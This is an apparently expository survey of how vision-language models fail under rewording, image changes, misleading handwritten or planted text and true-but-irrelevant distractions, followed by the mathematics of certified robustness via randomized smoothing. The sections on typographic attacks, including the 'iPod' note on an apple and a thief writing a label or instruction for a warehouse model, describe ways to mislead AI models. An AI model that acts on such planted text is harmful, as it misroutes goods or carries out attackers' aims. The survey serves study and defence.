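Testers can detect when a model ignores a change to the image or question by choosing a change that alters the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong on at least one, so it scores zero if testers give credit only when both answers are right.

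*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 open models from seven families on both kinds of variation, using 11 changes that a person might plausibly make. In six of its seven datasets, each question is a comparison of two pictures shown side by side, such as "Which animal has longer fur?", and the options are "left" and "right". The seventh, MMBench, has one picture per question and 3.7 options on average.

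Three changes reword the question, and three alter its meaning. Another three blur, brighten or rotate the picture, much like the milder settings in a corruption benchmark. The last two change the answer by changing only the pictures. One swaps the left and right pictures, and the other replaces the correct picture with one that makes the original answer wrong. A language model wrote the new questions, and the researchers manually checked those with altered meanings.

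### Correcting for guesses

Raw accuracy can make a variation that changes the answer look easier than the original question. Random guessing is right 25% of the time on a question with four options and one right answer. Negating the question makes the other three options right, so guessing is right 75% of the time. A model that gets 60% of the originals and 80% of the negated questions right therefore scores higher on the negated questions, but beats guessing by only 5 percentage points there, compared with 35 on the originals.

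Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy against *s*<sub>rand</sub>, the score expected from guessing:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s - s_{\text{rand}}}{1 - s_{\text{rand}}} & \text{if } s \ge s_{\text{rand}},\\[2ex] \dfrac{s - s_{\text{rand}}}{s_{\text{rand}}} & \text{if } s < s_{\text{rand}}. \end{cases}$$

A calibrated score is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 for answers that are always wrong. On MMBench, guessing gets 27% of the questions right, so an accuracy of 63.5% becomes (0.635 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect. In the example with the negated question, an accuracy of 60% on the original questions becomes 0.47, and 80% on the negated versions becomes 0.20.

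They also wanted a single number that separates confident correct answers from confident mistakes. For certainty, they use a method called conformal prediction, which lists the options that remain likely and sizes the list so that it contains the right answer about 90% of the time. If *k* of *n* options remain, certainty is 1 − (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). It is 1 if one option remains and 0 if the method can rule out none. Reliability combines this with accuracy:

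$$\text{reliability} = (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1) \times \text{certainty}.$$

A model with 75% accuracy and an average certainty of 0.6 has a reliability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A model with 30% accuracy and full certainty has a reliability of −0.4, which is worse than that of an equally inaccurate but less certain model. Models that behave differently can have the same reliability, since 65% accuracy with full certainty also gives 0.3.

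This formula gives zero at 50% accuracy, which is what guessing achieves with two options. For other datasets, Schmalfuss and colleagues first raise accuracy to the power *m* = log 2 / log(1/*s*<sub>rand</sub>), so that guessing still gives zero. For MMBench, *m* is about 0.53.

They say that when reliability is positive, certainty and calibrated accuracy are both at least as high. This is true for questions with two options, but on MMBench calibrated accuracy can be lower than reliability. For example, an accuracy of 63.5% with full certainty gives a reliability of 0.57 but a calibrated accuracy of only 0.5. The difference is at most 0.08, and the other six datasets have two options, so the effect on the averages is small.

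### Results on the 11 variations

The next table gives averages over the 22 models. Consistency is the share of questions where a model's answer stays the same after a change that preserves the correct answer, or differs after a change that alters it. It is also calibrated, so guessing would score 0.

| Change | Correct answer | Reliability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.29 | |
| Instruction instead of question | Same | 0.26 | 0.78 |
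| Shorter question | Same | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Wordier question | Same | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Blurred picture | Same | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Brightened picture | Same | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | Same | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| "Not" added | Different | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Antonym, such as "shorter" for "longer" | Different | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "Less" for "more" | Different | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Pictures swapped | Different | 0.29 | 0.46 |
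| Correct picture exchanged | Different | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Wordier questions lowered average reliability from 0.29 to 0.21, and antonyms lowered it to 0.10. Exchanging the pictures halved average reliability from 0.26 to 0.13 on the six datasets that allow this change. Those two averages exclude MMBench, which does not allow it.

With two options, a consistency of 0.00 means the models changed their answer after only half of the replacements, although the correct answer changed every time. Overlooking the new picture may not explain all of the lost reliability. Schmalfuss and colleagues chose the replacements by hand, and some of the new comparisons may have been harder than the old ones.

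Swapping the two pictures avoids this difficulty, since the model sees the same pictures and question. Average reliability did not fall, but a consistency of 0.46 means the models changed their answer in 73% of pairs. In the other 27%, they chose the same side both times and so were right exactly once. Comparing only the average accuracy of the two versions would not reveal this preference for one side.

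The models handled antonyms worst on questions about depth, where calibrated consistency was −0.34. They changed their answer on only a third of these questions. They were already poor at judging depth, with a reliability of 0.13 on the original questions, so many of the unchanged answers may come from habit more than from misreading the antonym.

Awkward wording may explain some failures on the negated questions. Few people would ask "Which animal has not longer fur?", and a model may have seen little text phrased that way. But antonyms such as "shorter" read naturally and lowered reliability more than negation did, so awkwardness cannot be the main reason models struggle with changes of meaning.

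InternVL2-40B had the highest average reliability across all versions, 0.40, and the original Qwen-VL had 0.06. Within a family, larger models generally did better. InternVL2's reliability rose from 0.09 with 1 billion parameters to 0.40 with 40 billion, and its consistency rose from 0.31 to 0.71. This is compatible with the finding that larger models do not flip less often, because reliability includes accuracy, and consistency here also requires a model to change its answer when the meaning changes. A small model that habitually gives the same answer fails to do that.

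A model's family mattered more for reliability than its size. For instance, InternVL2-2B was roughly as reliable as LLaVA-1.5-13B. Families trained on carefully selected data tended to be more reliable than those trained on far more web data, but the families also differ in other ways, so the data may not be the reason.

### Separating a changed input from a second try

A flip counts against a model's robustness only if the model would have repeated its answer to the unchanged input. Wani and colleagues read the option probabilities directly, so their results involve no random sampling. The open models in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* ran with random sampling turned off. The same setting may not be enough to make GPT-4o's answers repeatable. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a text-only study, reports that models accessed over the internet vary between identical runs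 even at the setting meant to remove randomness. An unknown part of GPT-4o's 8% flip rate under shifts may therefore be unrelated to the shift.

Current models' results can vary widely between runs even when the input stays the same. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of one set of 25 text problems in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run.

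Repeating both versions of a question separates the two effects. Let *p*<sub>a</sub> be the probability that the model gives answer *a* to the original input, and *q*<sub>a</sub> the probability that it gives *a* to the altered one. The chance that the two answers differ, minus the average chance that two tries on the same input differ, is

$$\Big(1-\sum_a p_a q_a\Big) - \frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(1-\sum_a p_a^2\Big)+\Big(1-\sum_a q_a^2\Big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2 .$$

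The result is zero only if the change does not alter the probability of any answer. Suppose a model says "red" 90% of the time and "green" 10% for the bus photograph, and 70% and 30% after a tilt. An answer to the original and an answer to the tilted version will differ 34% of the time. But two answers to the original will differ 18% of the time and two answers to the tilted version 42%, an average of 30%. The tilt therefore adds only four percentage points to the flip rate.

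### Humanity's First Exam

The November 2026 benchmark by Kelly and colleagues combines repeated runs with changed inputs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark's prompts form 136 families of four, of which 79 combine text with images and 57 use text alone. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each family consists of one starting question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. Changing the objects can change the correct answer, so repeating the original answer is not always correct.

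A model gets credit for a family on the main score only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four runs. The five best models averaged 86% on this score, compared with 96% to 98% for single tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. All 18 models tested scored between 7.6 and 80.1 points lower on this measure than on the one that credits success within four tries.

Each family has four prompts with four runs each, which makes 16 answers. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would pass only 61% of families. The best models passed far more, so their errors must fall mostly in a small number of families. If a model with 97% accuracy makes all its errors in 14% of families, about a fifth of its answers in those families are wrong. This could happen because one prompt in four fails nearly every time, which would be an effect of the changed input, or because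 all four prompts fail now and then, which would be random variation between runs.

The two headline percentages are not enough to distinguish these cases. Comparing single-prompt and family scores would not be enough either, because a family needs 16 correct answers and a single prompt needs only four. A fair control would compare 16 runs of one prompt with four runs of each of four variants. If varying the prompt did no harm in itself, the pass rates would be about equal, provided the variants are equally difficult.

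The five best models scored 100% when success within four tries was enough, so they could solve every family at least some of the time. By contrast, on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, the best of eight models failed more than a third of the questions on all three tries.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Rojas reports that mistakes about position, direction or a path made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Counting questions were also among the most sensitive to shifts of a few pixels.

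Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. This selection makes the remaining weaknesses of strong models easier to see, but it raises the benchmark's error rate above what a user with ordinary questions would experience.

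## Tests with misleading writing and irrelevant content

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, placing a short text across a picture changed GPT-4o's answers far more often than shifting or tilting the picture did. A person looking at the bus photograph can plainly see an added note, label or object, understands what it is, and knows that the bus is still red.

### A written word can override the object

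Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some units inside CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. They suspected that handwriting alone could therefore change how the model classifies an object, and tested this by mislabelling everyday items. In the best-known example, as The Decoder reported, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. The method needs no access to the model's parameters and, as OpenAI pointed out, requires only pen and paper.

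Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by printing a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. Printing "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and cut that of "chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. Printing "trash" made "waste container" the top answer for 95.4% of the 1,000 photographs. The rates were 62.2% for "shark" (great white shark), 46.5% for "meow" (Siamese cat) and 36.4% for "$$$" (piggy bank). They had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably be less effective.

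CLIP was also easy to fool with small perturbations. *Pixels still beat text* reports that perturbations computed for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, could make CLIP mistake almost any class for another.

### Why captions teach a model to read

CLIP's training rewards anything that helps match a picture with its own caption. If a picture shows a book cover and the caption gives the title, the model can match them by reading the cover, without recognising a book. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often this shortcut is available. They ran text-recognition software on almost two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 55% of the images contained text, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words.

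They then erased the text from images and used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image still matched its caption. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing similarly shaped areas elsewhere in the images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the text.

A model's tendency to rely on text in images can pass to new models through the training data it filters. The makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28, which favours images whose captions repeat the text in them. When Lin and colleagues trained new models on pairs of that kind, the models became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to recognise what pictures show. This is stronger evidence than the counts alone, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect.

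It is less clear whether vision-language models encode the meaning of a written word or mainly respond to its visual texture, a question Wang and Ma (2025) raise in *Textural or Textual*.

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test made of 1,162 photographs. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street, each object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. *SCAM* uses sticky notes because people already label things with them in offices and classrooms. Each photograph also has a clean version, with the word covered in the note's own colour, and a synthetic version, with the word typed back onto the note.

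Models choose between two answers, the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
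| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The two LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row, yet the larger one was right on 85% of the photographs. Its language model must make up for much of the encoder's weakness. Larger models do not always do better, however, since Gemma-3-12B did worse than Gemma-3-4B. Replacing the encoder in a LLaVA model with one that had done better on SCAM did not clearly help, and it lowered the model's overall accuracy.

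Training data made a large difference among the 99 CLIP-type models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested. One design scored 88.7% when trained on the CommonPool dataset, but 71.2% when trained on the part of CommonPool that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated highly. The filtered part is smaller and differs in other ways, but the result fits the account by Lin and colleagues.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwritten ones. For models that write answers, typed words match the average effect of handwritten ones better than their effect on individual photographs. The handwritten word misled these models on 325 photographs on average and the typed word on 297, but both words misled them on only 201 of the same photographs.

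### Harder texts

A model that scores high on SCAM may still do poorly on other misleading writing. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four models on SCAM and on two sets with more carefully chosen text. In SceneTAP, a program plans the words and their position so that they fit the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model writes misleading text to suit each picture. The table gives accuracy with the misleading text present.

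| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

The misleading text is probably the main reason for the open models' lower scores. On a sample drawn equally from all three sets, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% without the text and 57.1% with it. The questions in the three sets also differ, so the text is not the only reason for the lower scores. The strongest models of late 2026 are much newer than these four and may do better.

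Lu and colleagues also altered the misleading text to find out why it lowers accuracy. Blurring, tilting, shrinking or fading the words, or changing the font, raised average accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Replacing the words with neutral or meaningless ones, or removing them, raised it to 86.6%. The effect therefore depends mostly on the meaning of the text.

A further experiment with 1,810 pictures varied whether the replacement word could answer the question. Words irrelevant to the question did little harm, whether or not they fitted the picture. So for the question "What colour is the bus?", a sign reading "green" would be much more likely to mislead a model than one reading "bakery".

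### Distract-Bench: true statements that lead nowhere

While SCAM adds false labels to images, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added content that is true but should not affect the answer. Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, starts from 800 questions from MMMU, which covers university subjects, and two mathematics benchmarks, MathVision and MathVista. People wrote 100 example distractions. For each remaining question, GPT-5.5 looked up three similar examples and wrote an instruction for an image editor, GPT-Image2, which drew the addition into the picture. People then checked every result and kept 506.

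The instructions to GPT-5.5 require each addition to look useful and to support a specific line of reasoning that leads to a specific wrong answer. One example is a puzzle about five kittens. The addition circles a picture of five cats and accurately labels it "Five Cats", but a different picture is the correct answer.

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five models that other developers had made from it by training it to reason at length before answering. They also compared the standard and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The next table shows, in percentage points, the accuracy lost on Distract-Bench and the average loss under 20 visual corruptions, one of them a blank image. The corruption tests used larger sets of questions.

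| Model | Distraction | Corruption, mathematics | Corruption, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 6.3 | 6.4 | 12.3 |
| MMR1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| MM-Eureka | 9.7 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| R1-OneVision | 10.7 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| OpenVLThinker | 12.8 | 6.4 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 1.2 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 4.0 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

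The gap between the reasoning models and their base models was small under corruption and larger under distraction, although distraction did not uniformly lower accuracy more than corruption did. The same pattern appeared when Sun and colleagues applied the corruptions to the 506 Distract-Bench questions. Compared with their base models, the reasoning models kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under corruption, by 1.3 percentage points on average, but a smaller share under distraction, by 5.0 points.

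Five of the six comparisons use the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL, so a lucky run by that model would make all five reasoning models look worse. The sixth gap, for Qwen3-VL, is 14 questions. Reasoning also does not always come with a larger loss. GPT-5, which can reason before it answers, lost 3.6 points, while the older GPT-4o lost 7.5.

### How a label enters the reasoning

One item shows a chart of a night's sleep and asks how many complete sleep cycles it contains. The reference answer is four. The edited chart has the label "5 REM periods" and red arrows pointing to the periods of REM sleep.

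Vision-R1 began with the label and noted that there are five REM periods. It then assumed that each REM period is part of a complete cycle and concluded that there are five cycles. The label is true, but if the reference answer is right, at least one REM period must lie outside a complete cycle. Six of the eight open models answered five. Qwen2.5-VL counted the cycles on the chart, did not mention the label, and answered four. OpenVLThinker mentioned the five REM periods and still answered four, so a model can mention a distraction without being misled by it.

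Across the benchmark, wrong answers mention the added content much more often than right ones do (53% versus 9% for GPT-5). Sun and colleagues infer that models often use the distractions in their reasoning and make mistakes as a result, as in the sleep item. The counts overstate how often this happens, because they include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer that mentioned the distraction on about 57 questions, but its number of correct answers fell by only 18.

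### Unrelated pictures and stray hints

Most extra content in everyday inputs is not designed to lead a model to a particular wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues test something closer to this ordinary clutter in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026). They added either an unrelated generated picture or a stray piece of text to school science questions. For example, they put "The Earth is actually flat" before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. Their benchmark, I-ScienceQA, has 8,100 items.

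Averaged over the 15 models with complete results, irrelevant text lowered scores more than unrelated pictures did. Adding an irrelevant hint lowered scores by 5.1 points on questions that had no hint and by 2.5 points when it was mixed into an existing one. Adding an unrelated picture lowered scores by 1.5 points on questions without a picture and by 0.3 points on questions that already had one. But on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about real scenes, Qwen2-VL lost more from an unrelated picture (10.2 points) than from added text (5.1 points).

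The reasoning models did no worse here than a comparable non-reasoning model. When a stray hint was added, the reasoning models MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker lost 6.7 and 5.8 points, compared with 7.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MM-Eureka had lost more than Qwen2.5-VL on Distract-Bench, where each addition offers a plausible next step. Long reasoning may be a weakness mainly when the added content offers such a step. A small OpenAI model lost at most 1.9 points, but it is unclear whether it was a reasoning model. The paper calls it o4-mini in the text and GPT-4o mini in the results, and only o4-mini is a reasoning model.

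Liu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **An instruction to ignore irrelevant content** raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy with an unrelated picture from 63.3% to 73.8%. But the picture had not lowered its accuracy in the first place, so the instruction must have helped in some other way. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of two larger models.
- **Training on distracted questions** raised LLaVA-7B from 51.5% to 64.6% on new questions with an unrelated picture, and Qwen2-VL-7B from 81.4% to 86.5%. Part of this gain may come from practice with school science questions. Testing the trained models on undistracted questions would show how much.
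- **A robust CLIP**, an image encoder fine-tuned to resist imperceptible perturbations, made little difference to LLaVA-7B.

### When a label is evidence

Labels usually name the thing they are attached to, so a model that ignored them would make other mistakes. Suppose a label is 19 times as likely to appear beside the thing it names as beside something else. If a jar of white powder is equally likely to contain salt or sugar, the label "salt" makes salt 95% likely. If an apple is labelled "iPod" and the picture alone favours "apple" by 1,000 to 1, the label lowers those odds to about 53 to 1. "Apple" is still clearly the better answer, so CLIP's mistake was to give the label far too much weight.

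Tests that contain only misleading text cannot distinguish a model that uses text appropriately from one that always ignores it. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of earlier benchmarks and defences. They point out that real tasks often require both recognising objects and reading text. For example, a driving system has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs.

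Lu and colleagues propose a defence that replaces suspicious text in two copies of the picture, using a different unrelated word in each, and accepts a new answer only if the model gives it for both copies. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that misleading text had caused. But on ordinary questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its usual score with the defence, and 40% when a single edited copy was used. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead uses an image encoder that can be told to read the text or to ignore it, but someone still has to know which instruction suits the question.

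Even an addition that people have checked can change the right answer. One Distract-Bench item shows the graph of a constant function and asks whether the function is even, meaning that it has the same value at *x* and −*x*. The added note says that the function is defined only for *x* ≥ 0. It then has no values at negative *x* and is not even, so the correct answer changes from yes to no. At least six of the eight open models reasoned this way, while Qwen2.5-VL overlooked the note and gave the original answer. Items like this penalise models for taking the added text into account. The gap between Qwen2.5-VL and its reasoning versions is only 9 to 33 questions, so a modest number of such items could account for much of it.

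### The same label by accident or by design

A misleading label, like a tilted photograph, can be an accident or an attack. In a warehouse that sorts parcels with a vision-language model, an old label saying "books" on a reused box might cause glassware to go to the wrong shelf. A thief could write the same label on purpose, so the photograph alone is not enough to determine which threat model applies.

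SCAM cannot show how often old labels would cause errors by accident, because its contributors deliberately chose words that did not match the objects, and most real labels do match. Its accuracy losses probably overstate the harm from labels that appear by chance.

The same losses may underestimate the effect of the thief's writing. The thief can choose the word, size and position, and accuracy on SCAM fell as the notes got larger. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 99% on SCAM but 55% on SELF, which suggests how much well-chosen text might add to the loss. The thief can also choose which wrong answer to aim for without computing anything, though the label has to look ordinary to any worker who sees it. If the model also acts on what it reads, the thief could write an instruction instead of a name. The warehouse would therefore need to measure worst-case accuracy over the labels a thief might plausibly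 write, including labels written after studying the model's earlier mistakes.

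## What can be proved about small and meaningful changes

In VLM-RobustBench, heavy grain lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models by only about five points, but much fainter perturbations computed to mislead a model can make it describe a different scene. Both can happen with the same model because random noise almost never points in a harmful direction. The same geometry makes it possible to prove that certain changes cannot alter an answer, though so far only for very small changes.

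### Why random noise misses a nearby error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "red" if the total exceeds a threshold. If every possible image is a point in space, the versions of the bus photograph that the classifier gets wrong fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let *d* be the distance from the photograph to that boundary, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

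Now add Gaussian noise, which changes each number independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian amounts, and because the squares of the weights add up to 1 for a direction of length 1, it also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ is the chance that this part exceeds *d*:

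$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 away. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical length of the noise is σ√*n* = 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. A well-chosen change of 0.233 therefore makes the classifier wrong, even though it is right on 99% of random changes 167 times as long.

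How faint that change looks depends on the classifier's weights. If all the weights have the same size, the attacker needs to move each number by only 0.15/255. Image files can't store a change that small because they only store whole steps of 1/255, but changing about 15% of the numbers by one step each would have the same effect. If the classifier used only one number, that number would have to change by 59/255.

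The boundary moves away very slowly as the error rate in noise falls. At one error in a million, it is still only 0.475 away. A change of 8/255 in every number has length 12.2. An evenly weighted linear classifier that withstood this change would have an error rate in the same noise below one in 10³⁰⁰⁰, which is too low for any test with random noise to confirm.

### What the linear assumption leaves out

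A neural network's boundary is curved, so the formula may not hold for it. Ford and colleagues checked several image classifiers by comparing the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to the linear prediction.

Individual images can deviate from the formula. One ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a miniature poodle on 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. By the formula, the nearest "poodle" error should be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack made the classifier label the image as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the "indri" region were a half-space that close, it would contain at least 38% of the noisy copies. Unless the classifier labelled that many copies "indri", the boundary there must curve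 away from the photograph.

The formula could also fail completely for some shapes of error region. In the example with σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies lie at a distance of 38.6 to 39.0 from the photograph. A model that failed only on images more than about 38.96 away would have the same 1% error rate but no errors near the photograph. A very thin error region could instead lie right beside the photograph and contain almost none of the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues report one real exception, a classifier of handwritten digits whose training had made it resist small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise.

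The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds whatever the shape of the model's error region. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of the copies of a photograph made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then at least half of all such copies lie within 2.33σ of an input the model gets wrong. The bound does not guarantee an error near the clean photograph.

### Randomised smoothing

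Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use accuracy in noise to build a classifier with a guarantee. Instead of running a model once, they run it on many noisy copies of the image and return the most common answer. Suppose the model answers "red" on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. Then the majority answer provably stays "red" after any change δ whose length satisfies

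$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The number *R* is called the certified radius. Changing the photograph by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The proof rests on the worst case among all possible models that answer "red" on a share *p* of the old cloud, which is the model whose share of "red" answers falls most when the cloud moves. Its "red" region is the same half-space as before, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move it still answers "red" on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the copies, which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than *R*. No other model's share falls further, so the guarantee holds for any neural network, whatever the shape of its boundary.

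With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. After a change of length 0.2, at least 68% of the noisy copies would still get the answer "red". But a change of 8/255 in every number is 38 times as long as the radius. The radius covers changes of 8/255 in only about 100 of the 150,528 numbers, or changes of 0.21/255 in all of them.

In practice nobody can compute *p* exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely answer and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability. If that limit is above one half, the procedure certifies a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is too large. Otherwise it gives no certificate. The table gives their results for 500 ImageNet photographs, using the noise level that worked best at each radius. The last column converts each radius into an equal change to every number in a 224 by 224 image.

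| Certified radius | Correct with a certificate | Correct on unaltered images | Equal change to every number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same answer, the method could certify a radius of only about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation. Reaching a radius of 12.2 would take a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Higher resolution does not solve this. A picture with twice as many pixels along each side can tolerate roughly twice the noise, but a change of 8/255 in every number also becomes twice as long.

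Certification is also slow. Each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the standard test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the result of the sampling.

### A proved bound and a measured success rate

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while certificates give a lower limit. If a model answers correctly on 50% of images and each of those answers has a certificate at some radius, its worst-case accuracy at that radius is at least 50%, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Images without a certificate may also be safe from changes within that radius.

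*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports lower and upper limits on worst-case accuracy for a system built on CLIP, with changes of length 1. The system averages the encoder's features over noisy copies of each image, adds a denoising network, and uses a small classifier trained to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet classes. Its worst-case accuracy could be between 50% and about 87%.

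The upper figure is probably far too high. The attack tried to make an image's features as different as possible from the original ones, without aiming at a wrong class. With changes of length 16, the strongest version left only 0.6% of images with features that still resembled the originals, but accuracy stayed at 86%. The attack moved the features a long way without pushing them across the boundary between classes, and an attack aimed at that boundary might reduce accuracy much further.

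The certificates were weaker when CLIP matched photographs with captions without an extra classifier. It ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of unaltered photographs, but had a certificate for only 16.8% at a radius of 0.25. Many captions describe similar scenes, which leaves little distance between the best match and the next one.

### Certificates for models that write answers

Smoothing counts how often a model gives each answer on a fixed list. CLIP users can write a new list of categories at any time, and *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) points out that each new list needs a new certificate, which must be produced quickly. Smoothing of this kind doesn't apply to models that write sentences, because they have no fixed list of answers.

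In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Red" and "The bus is red", and then select the most common group. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6 to certify that changes to an image would not stop it from declining harmful requests. The average certified radius with 100 noisy copies of an image was about half as large as with 10,000. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, and processing 1,000 took 38 seconds. The certificates cover changes to the image only.

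The second model can make mistakes. If it confuses two kinds of answer at a rate *e* in both directions, and *q* is the lower limit on the share it counts for the winner, the corrected limit is

$$p \ge \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

When *q* is above one half, the corrected limit is at least *q*, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that *q* is safe to use even if *e* is unknown, provided *e* is below one half. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are equally common in both directions. Suppose a model says "red" on half of the noisy copies, and the judge mistakes a fifth of the other answers for "red" but never mistakes "red" for another answer. The judge then counts 60% as "red", and the procedure certifies a positive radius when the correct radius is zero. The certified radius would still be valid for the model and judge taken together, because the procedure counted their combined output.

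An attacker may also change the image and the text at once. Separate certificates for image and text do not guarantee robustness in this case, because two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate and apply it to a filter that flags unsafe combinations of image and text. On 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average certified image radius was 3.76 if the attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 if only the image could change. Computing the full joint certificate took about 500 seconds per input.

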